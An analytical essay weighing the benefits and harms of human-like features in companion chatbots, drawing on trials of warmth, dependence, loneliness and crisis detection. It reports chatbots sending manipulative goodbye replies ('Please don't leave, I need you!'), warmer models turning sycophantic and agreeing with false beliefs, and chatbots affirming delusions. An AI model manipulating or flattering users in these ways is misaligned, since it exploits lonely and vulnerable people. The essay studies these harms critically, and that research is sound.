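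### Personality settings and signs of dependence

Altman's phrase "only if you want it" suggests letting users set how human-like the chatbot is. Whether this reduces harm depends on who changes the setting. In the invented app, "I missed you" gave 200,000 units of comfort and did 150,000 units of harm. If the developer turns the message off by default, and everyone who would enjoy it turns it on but nobody who would suffer does, the net benefit rises from 50,000 to 200,000. But if only half of the people who would enjoy it turn it on, along with everyone who would suffer, there is a net loss of 50,000.

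The second outcome is plausible because loneliness may make people both keener on the message and more vulnerable to it. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites research linking lower wellbeing to heavy companion use, frequent confiding and weak support from other people.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives another reason for care, because attachment was highest when the model was moderately "relationship-seeking", a quality that included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers varied this quality by adjusting the model's internal activity. A user who turned the warmth down from maximum to medium might therefore grow more attached, and many people would probably choose medium, since participants also liked it best.

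Developers could instead look for signs of dependence and respond only to the users who show them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes these signs in companion chats, such as turning to the chatbot more and more for reassurance. One user complained to a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". That could be a sign of dependence or a line in a romance that the user is enjoying.

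Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many users. Suppose 20,000 of the invented app's million users are dependent, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 dependent users and 49,000 others, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if the app only asks gently how the user is doing, but such flags would be a poor basis for cutting people off from a companion they value.

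### How free the choice is

Mill would have stopped someone from crossing the unsafe bridge if they were too absorbed to think about the danger, and critics can argue that companion chatbots produce this kind of absorption. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet these versions made people sadder about each week's conversations ending and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so the participants were coming to want something they liked less. The researchers conclude that first impressions, which developers often use to train chatbots, overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later.

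Some users also never clearly decide to have a companion. Vera, a 44-year-old American, is in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude that she calls Teddy. She told Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, that she had not set out to find a companion and "it just kind of happened". People fall in love with each other this way too, but companies do not usually adjust a human partner's personality to keep customers. *"Death" of a Chatbot* also cites evidence that some users carry on with a companion despite the distress it causes them. It is hard to say that these users are judging for themselves what is comforting.

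Defenders can fairly reply that wanting something more than one enjoys it falls well short of losing the ability to choose. The relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at parting by about 6 points out of 100, and much of the increase over time came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a wide spectrum of involvement and reports that a review of 12 studies did not find that bonds with chatbots and robots amount to true attachment or a distinct addiction. Twelve studies are too few to rule out that some users become addicted, but they don't support treating every user as incapable of choosing.

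The evidence better supports changing when and how people choose. A preference on the first day is weak evidence of what someone will endorse later, so a developer could ask again after a month, ideally after a few days without the feature. The developer could also make the warmth as easy to turn off as to turn on. Mike Elgan, a technology journalist, complains in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that OpenAI has shown it can switch off displays of feeling for teenagers but leaves them on for adults. A company that believes in adult choice could address much of this complaint by letting adults turn them off too.

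## How much of the benefit comes from human-likeness

Supporters of warm, human-like chatbots assume that a plainer chatbot would help people less. Much of the evidence doesn't test this. Some studies measure engagement, such as how many messages people send, and not user benefit. Other studies measure a real gain, such as less loneliness, but compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. If the chatbot users feel better, the chatbot probably helped them, but the help may have come from its advice or from users putting their worries into words, rather than from its warmth.

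PsyPost describes a typical trial in which researchers randomly assigned 120 severely lonely students to use Replika regularly or to a control group. The Replika users shared their feelings with it, but they also took psychological assessments and got help with their studies. Any of these activities could have led to an improvement, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of Replika's affectionate manner.

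Research on health chatbots often has the same limitation. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier meta-analyses found chatbots could reduce depression and anxiety, but mainly compared programmes that included a chatbot with programmes that didn't. To learn what a human-like feature adds, researchers have to compare the same chatbot with and without it.

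### Relief after one conversation

The strongest evidence that warmth helps comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In one experiment, 1,381 adults recruited online talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. The first was a caring companion called Jessie. The second was a general assistant instructed to be formal, concise and impersonal. The third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants used 100-point scales to rate their loneliness before and after the chat, and how much they felt heard.

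| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Impersonal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

Loneliness fell by 6.6 points more with the companion than with the assistant, an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the companion user would have about a 61% chance of having had the larger drop. The companion beat the limited chatbot by 9.2 points, so replacing it with a capable but impersonal assistant removed about 70% of that advantage.

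This experiment varied several features at once, and any of them could have mattered. Jessie had a caring tone, a human name and a notice saying "Jessie is writing". The assistant had no personal name, displayed "Processing your request, please wait" and labelled its messages as AI-generated. Participants also thought Jessie performed better, although feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than perceived performance did.

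The assistant was also a poor stand-in for the less human-like chatbot a developer would consider, because it avoided personal conversation altogether. A chatbot with no human name and no claim to have feelings could still ask about a user's bad day and respond to the details, which might make people feel heard. The experiment therefore supports attentive, caring conversation, but it is weak evidence that a message like "I missed you" helps.

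Another experiment in the series tested whether people benefit from believing they are talking to a human. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among 54 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, by 9.9 points among 32 who had been misled into thinking it was a person, and by 7.1 points among 46 who talked to a real person. Relative to the spread of scores, the three drops were similar. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the 63% of people who saw through the deception, so the 32 believers may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

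Kleinert isolated the effect of a human label more cleanly by giving 492 people replies prepared in advance. The AI's replies created more closeness than human ones only when they were labelled as human. The two sets of results can both be right, because closeness and relief from loneliness are different outcomes. In any case, a developer who discloses that the chatbot is an AI cannot offer users a benefit that depends on their believing it is human.

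### Relief over days and weeks

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a seven-day experiment, in which 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during each chat. Immediately afterwards, it was about 5 points lower than in the control group.

The experiment shows that chats can relieve loneliness repeatedly, but not that the relief lasts. The researchers compared the control group with people who had just finished a chat, and those people may have felt no better than anyone else by the next morning. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, and the researchers suggest that participants may have taken the daily questions as a sign that someone cared. The experiment didn't include a plain chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much of the relief came from the companion's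 warmth.

Results over two weeks are less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each day, they texted another first-year student chosen at random, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

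The researchers based the support that the chatbot, Sam, gave students on findings from relationship science (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). The trial didn't include a less warm version of Sam, so it couldn't directly measure the effect of the warmth. But if talking to Sam was no better than writing a sentence in a journal, the warmth probably didn't add much, unless a colder Sam would have made students lonelier.

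*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, a measure that includes whether people feel they belong in their community.

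Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more. By the last day, this correlation was very strong (0.71). It doesn't show that human-likeness produces the benefit, because the researchers didn't vary how human-like Replika was. People who wanted company more at the start also tended to see Replika as more human-like, and they may have been more inclined to think it was helping. When the researchers used the separate social health questionnaire instead of asking people what Replika had done for them, the link with human-likeness disappeared.

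These trials could have missed a modest benefit. With fewer than 80 people finishing in each group, the Replika trial would usually have detected only an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the companion's advantage over the assistant in the 15-minute experiment. But a much larger French trial did not find even a small benefit. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in this trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), loneliness increased over 28 days of daily personal conversations with AI, even though participants enjoyed them. Participants chose their own AI tool, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of human-likeness either.

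Researchers can test a single human-like feature over several weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues tested relationship-seeking behaviour over the same length of time, and it lost much of its appeal. If the comfort people get from a warm chatbot fades in the same way, a 15-minute experiment will overstate the benefit to regular users.

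### Social skills in health chatbots

Health research offers more direct comparisons. Qin and colleagues combined 25 experiments (4,525 participants) that compared a chatbot with good social skills to the same chatbot with few or none. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
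|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The effect on psychological outcomes, such as stress, mood and feeling supported, is the best evidence in this field that a chatbot's manner can benefit people. Improvements in some of these are real gains, but feeling supported is close to an opinion of the conversation, and a chatbot can make someone feel supported without helping with the underlying problem.

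The effects on use and health could both be zero. Only five of the 31 studies in the wider review measured health outcomes, and those five mostly measured what people intended to do, such as get vaccinated or cook a recommended recipe. Results also conflict. In one study, people reported less intense chronic pain after using an empathetic chatbot, but in another, a chatbot's social skills did not make smokers more motivated to quit.

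"Social skills" is also a broader category than human-likeness. The most common skill was empathy, which 18 of the studies tested. Six had the chatbot describe experiences or feelings of its own, such as how it coped with exam nerves, and others added jokes or small talk. But some had the chatbot explain a diagnosis, ask open questions or refer back to what the user had said, all of which a chatbot can do without seeming like a person. The meta-analysis therefore measures the effect of good conversation better than the effect of human-likeness, and a developer could not use the average effect to justify giving a chatbot a made-up past.

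The studies were also published between 2008 and 2023, so most of them probably tested chatbots much less fluent than today's. Newer experiments are needed to show whether adding a name or a joke makes less difference when a chatbot already converses well, or whether a joke works better when the rest of the conversation is good.

### More messages, but not more trust

Human-like features can increase engagement even in a short conversation about everyday topics. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes. They separately varied the chatbot's presentation (including a human name, emoji, informal language and uneven response times) and its sociability (including empathy, warmth and follow-up questions).

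Each set of features made the chatbot seem somewhat more human-like, and the two together had the largest effect, about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. People who talked to the most human-like version sent more messages than those who talked to the plainest (by 0.25 standard deviations). They didn't trust it more, as measured by how many points they entrusted to it in a game with real rewards. The difference between the two versions was almost exactly zero (0.002 standard deviations).

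This design separates presentation from sociability, although each still combines several features. The researchers measured engagement and trust but not wellbeing, so the study doesn't show whether anyone benefited. The extra messages may not reflect greater interest, because the human-like chatbot wrote more without being told to and people wrote more in reply. The researchers think each side encouraged the other. Results also differed between countries, which the averages don't show.

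The meta-analysis by Klein that Ferrario and colleagues describe has a similar gap, because it measured social responses such as rapport and trust. It found a small positive effect, which is more credible because the analysis also included unpublished experiments, and researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

Trust can even be harmful. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) asked 1,256 people to use a financial advice system with different human-like designs. People who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, and those who trusted it more thought its advice was less risky to follow. Among people who knew little about finance, seeing the adviser as human-like was linked to greater confidence in its competence and so to less perceived risk, but among those who knew a lot, it was linked to more perceived risk.

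Some of that extra trust may help a nervous beginner if the advice is good, but it may cost them their savings if the advice is bad. The developer can't count trust as a benefit without knowing how often the chatbot's advice is good. The study's main analysis also concerns how human-like people thought the adviser was. That depends partly on the person, so the analysis doesn't fully isolate the effect of the design.

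### What people prefer

Studies conflict on whether people prefer more human-like chatbots. In a separate survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues of 1,100 people in ten countries, 76% said they would like a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. *HumT DumT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) developed a measure of how human-like text sounds and applied it to more than 400,000 examples from data on people's preferences and use of chatbots. It found that people tended to prefer the less human-like text.

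The two results may concern different human-like features. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made their chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' user study complained that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative, and that a phrase like "I can imagine that feeling" could be misleading. Someone who asks for a more human-like chatbot may want it to follow the conversation better but not to talk about its feelings.

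Neither result fully isolates the effect of a single feature. Replies in a preference dataset differ in many ways, and a friendly reply may lose because it is long-winded rather than because it is friendly. But Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human-like and found that it performed just as well. This is good evidence that developers can remove much of a general-purpose assistant's human-like tone without making it less useful. It doesn't show that a lonely person would get the same comfort from the plainer version.

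A 2026 study suggests that the kind of personality matters too. According to UX Magazine, Santiago Castiello and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 different psychological profiles and had people talk briefly to two versions. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants felt closer to the version that resembled them. The underlying model stayed the same, so the comparison isolates personality fairly well. But feeling close to a chatbot can lead to comfort or dependence, and a chatbot that mirrors its user may also be less likely to tell them something they don't want to hear.

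### Messages that delay a goodbye

Chatbots that try to stop people leaving are the clearest case of engagement without evident benefit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, including Replika and Character.AI, 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never replied manipulatively.

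The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered the goodbye with one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The neutral reply in that experiment was plainer than the one in the table.

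| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

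This experiment isolates the feature very well because only the chatbot's reply to the goodbye varied. Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The promise of "one more thing" had the largest effect, an increase of about 1.3 standard deviations in the number of messages. That is several times larger than the effects of warmth on loneliness or of human-like design on engagement.

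In a repeat of the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people, the message made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more, so expected enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so users didn't need to have formed much of a bond first.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the pleading chatbot with "You take care of yourself too". Human-likeness probably matters most in producing this politeness, since few people would worry about offending software that didn't seem human. The promise of "one more thing" depends less on human-likeness, because it holds people by making them curious, as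 a television cliffhanger does.

The researchers didn't measure loneliness or wellbeing, so they can't rule out that some people gained something from the extra minute and a half. But a developer would need evidence of that gain before counting it, and a longer session isn't evidence of it. Developers also couldn't reliably detect the problem from complaints. People disliked the clinging replies, but the most effective message made them no more likely to say they would quit than a neutral farewell did.

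### The benefits a developer can count

A developer can fairly claim that a caring chatbot gives some people modest, brief relief from loneliness after a conversation. The best experiment studied adults recruited online who were only moderately lonely on average, and the relief came from several features together. There is also good evidence that social skills in health chatbots help people feel better and more supported, but not that they make people healthier. None of these experiments showed that a human name, a claim to have feelings or a message such as "I missed you" makes people less lonely over several weeks.

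The benefit of warmth is most uncertain for the people who may need it most. Some of them describe benefits that an average across mostly unaffected adults could hide. Their accounts are a good reason to test warm and plain chatbots with them in particular, but can't show how they would have felt with a chatbot that was attentive and patient without ever claiming to love them.

Developers could test a feature's benefit at a reasonable cost. A trial would need about 400 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about half the companion's advantage over the assistant. One group would use the chatbot with the feature, and the other would use the closest version without it. After four weeks, the developer would measure loneliness at a random time of day rather than right after a chat. Even with extra people to allow for dropouts, this trial would be far smaller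 than a pilot to measure rare crises, so a developer who can't yet measure a feature's rarest harms can still test whether it has a benefit worth weighing against them.

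## How likely and how severe the harms are

The harms linked to human-like features range from acting on a wrong answer to suicide. To weigh any of them, a developer needs to know how many users suffer the harm and how many of them would have avoided it with a less human-like chatbot. Researchers can estimate both numbers for mild effects, such as sadness when a conversation ends. For severe harms, they have rough estimates of how many users show warning signs, but almost no evidence of how many of those cases were caused by the chatbot's human-likeness.

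### Misplaced trust and oversharing

Trusting a chatbot too much is usually harmless when its answer is right, so it matters whether warmth makes answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies to be warmer. The new replies had more empathy, validation and informal language but were meant to keep the same content. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions 1,625 questions with checkable answers.

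The warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9 points). The average increase grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm version sympathised and agreed.

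Warmth itself probably caused most of the warm models' loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models' shorter replies explained only a small part of the loss. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

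The experiment used models from 2024, so the gap may be different in current ones. How much harm it does depends on how often users act on the answers, which the experiment didn't test. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 10% of medical questions wrong and users follow half of its advice. They will act on a wrong answer 5% of the time. If warmth raises the error rate by 8.6 percentage points and persuades users to follow 60% of the advice, they will act on a wrong answer about 11% of the time. The 60% is invented, but Reani and colleagues found that people who saw a financial adviser as more human-like trusted it more.

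Warmth seems to matter less for oversharing. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, and asked participants how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it. Comfort averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and the relationship-seeking versions raised it by only 2.5 points. The topic had a larger effect: people assigned to talk about their emotions were 4 points more comfortable than people assigned to talk about government policy in the first week, and 9 points more comfortable by the fourth. Making the chatbot colder would therefore prevent little oversharing, and a developer would do better to limit what the company stores. The trial measured comfort and did not track whether anyone's private information leaked.

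### Emotional dependence in randomised trials

Two large trials have tested whether human-like features cause emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the one that MIT and OpenAI ran together. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, practical conversations or conversations on any topic they chose. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

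Neither the assigned voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports better results for voice. Voice users in this trial were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison is less reliable than one between the whole randomized groups, because the chatbot itself can affect how long people use it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the heavy users in each may still differ. For example, someone who spends an hour a day with a dull chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends an hour a day with an engaging one.

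The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that human-like features are harmless. With about 330 people using each mode, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more. The versions also differed less in human-likeness than their names suggest. When Phang and colleagues ran automated detectors over the conversations, they found signs of emotional or relationship-building language more often in the text chatbot's messages than in those of either voice version. Participants ended the month less lonely on average but were also spending less time with other people. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether these changes would have happened without one.

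Kirk and colleagues varied human-likeness more precisely, using five versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Besides their four-week trial, they ran one in which 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

The researchers tracked each participant's sadness at parting ("wanting") and enjoyment ("liking") over the month. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Comparing emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version to policy discussions with a colder one, the difference was one extra person for every 11.

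One in 23 is about 43,000 people per million, so if the pattern is early dependence, this harm is common. But about a fifth of the people who talked to the colder versions showed the same pattern, and a rising score for sadness at parting is much less serious than a damaged life. The statistical evidence for the one-in-23 figure is only moderate. A developer should treat the figure as a good reason to run longer trials, not as a count of people harmed.

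The same trial found no average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero. These results are precise enough to make it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a warm chatbot does the typical adult much harm within a month.

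They are much weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If 1% of users declined by a full standard deviation, which is a large drop, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within that interval.

Kirk and colleagues also tested memory by letting some chatbots see a participant's earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it didn't affect their emotional or social health. This is useful evidence on a feature that lawmakers have found hard to regulate. However, a month of short conversations gives a chatbot much less to draw on than a year with a companion chatbot would.

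The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotions every day ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. So the emotional conversations may have taken the place of something better without hurting anyone. The researchers hadn't assigned people randomly between the two trials, so this comparison is less certain.

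Habits can also form without human-like features. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a follow-up to what appears to be Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika and word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

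### Heavy users and withdrawal from people

OpenAI's data suggest that a few people account for most of the problem, which makes averages a poor guide to it. Phang and colleagues used automated detectors to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 users of that mode on at least one day. They then followed about 6,000 of the power users for up to three months.

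Even among these power users, most triggered a typical detector rarely or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Most users' emotional language stayed level or declined over time, but in a small group it increased. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

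In the randomised trial, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT the most also became more dependent on it and spent less time with other people. Heavy use may cause dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more. A divorce or a bereavement could also lead to both heavy use and dependence. The trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it can't separate these explanations.

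A human-like feature could still do harm by turning more people into heavy users, even if it has no effect on anyone else. The trial provides slight evidence of this. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic, the closest to how a companion app works. But that tenth was only about 98 people spread over nine conditions, so this could easily be chance. A developer with millions of users could test whether a feature has this effect by releasing it to a random half of them and comparing how many people in each half use the chatbot for several hours a day.

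The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later. Those who were more engaged with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

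The researchers suggest that chatbots take the place of human company. That is plausible, but they measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all in the second survey, so causation could run the other way. Someone whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot because they're alone. Initial chatbot use didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use. The proposed effect was also small, since a person whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of lost time with people. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't complete the second survey, and people who had the worst year may have been less likely to answer.

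Conversations collected in *From Reliance to Overreliance* show how the two explanations can both be true of one person. Participants tended to describe a problem, receive support and return with another. One told a chatbot that it was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Loneliness seems to have led that person to the chatbot, and the chatbot's support may then have made finding someone else less urgent.

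None of this evidence shows how much human-like features contribute to withdrawal from other people. Everyone in the Character.AI study used a service built around human-like characters, so there was no comparison with a less human-like chatbot.

### Psychosis-like episodes, self-harm and death

The most severe harms are episodes in which people lose touch with reality, injure themselves or die by suicide. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who developed delusions, and explains that this can happen when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Agreement is not itself a human-like feature, but Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that warmth increases it, particularly for sad users who already hold a false belief. This is the best experimental evidence that human-like design could contribute to delusions,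 but the experiment used isolated factual questions, and getting one wrong is much less serious than having a delusion.

Relationship-seeking chatbots can also change what people believe about AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with one raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. The shift was small, and most participants still didn't think AI was conscious. But a single conversation had no clear effect, so a short test would miss the change that comes with repeated contact.

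OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. The table gives the figures.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users per million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
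| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

Many of these people would have been suicidal or manic anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were in crisis, so the chatbot didn't necessarily harm them. OpenAI didn't compare them with users of a less human-like version. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The same people may also appear week after week, so adding up the weekly figures wouldn't give a yearly total.

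Detection errors could also make the estimate much too high or too low. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 users in a million are planning suicide, and the detector catches 400 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 1,400 people, close to OpenAI's figure, but more than two-thirds of them would not be planning suicide. A detector that missed most cases and made few false alarms would instead give an estimate far below the true number.

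Training can change how a chatbot responds to these users. OpenAI estimated that, after an update, GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in the three areas. Outside clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. A feature's risk therefore depends partly on the model, and an estimate for one model may be wrong for the next. OpenAI chose the standards and test cases itself, and it measured replies rather than what happened to the people who received them.

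In *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Chakarian (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had released its first report on how teenagers use its products. The failure in the headline illustrates how a system can recognise danger in a test and still not bring help to the person in danger.

### Why rare harms escape trials

A trial in which nobody dies can seem reassuring, but it rules out very little. Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of suffering some event during the trial. The probability that none of *n* people suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

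upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

Even if none of the 981 people who finished the MIT–OpenAI trial had a grave crisis, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million. That is 300 times the 10 per million assumed for "I missed you" in the invented app. The table shows the same calculation for other trials, again assuming that nobody had a crisis.

| Study | People who finished | Highest rate not ruled out, per million |
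|---|---|---|
| Replika compared with word games | 155 | 19,000 |
| MIT–OpenAI trial | 981 | 3,000 |
| Main trial by Kirk and colleagues | about 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Trial needed to rule out 10 per million | 300,000 | 10 |

The trials rule out less harm than the table suggests, because its limits apply only to the weeks of each trial. Even if the risk stayed constant, a limit of 3,000 per million over four weeks would allow about 40,000 per million over a year. Participants in both large trials also had short daily tasks, while the people most at risk may talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

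Trials can also miss harm when participants drop out. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined the MIT–OpenAI trial and only 981 finished, a dropout rate of more than 60%. Most of those who left probably lost interest, but anyone who left because they were in crisis would not be among the 981. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored their participants continuously to protect them, but this could have prevented some of the harm their trial might otherwise have measured.

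The 3/*n* rule also assumes that nobody would suffer the event without the feature, which isn't true of suicide. Suppose 100 people in every million would die by suicide in a year without an affectionate feature, and 110 would with it. To detect the difference reliably, a trial would need to follow about 16 million people with the feature and 16 million without it for a year. No pilot could be that large, and it would be wrong to run one to count deaths.

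### What a death can show

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Families have sued over other deaths.

A case like this can show that it is possible for a person with family, friends and professional help to tell a chatbot what she tells nobody else. If a conversation record shows a chatbot encouraging someone to die or to hide their plans, engineers can also identify a mechanism to fix. A developer doesn't need to know how common such replies are before trying to prevent them.

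A developer can't calculate a feature's death rate from a single case. That requires knowing how many deaths the feature caused and how many people used it. Ten deaths among a million users would be a rate a thousand times higher than ten among a billion. News reports don't supply the number of deaths, since they cover only those that a family links to a chatbot and makes public. Many relatives never see the conversations, and others may keep them private.

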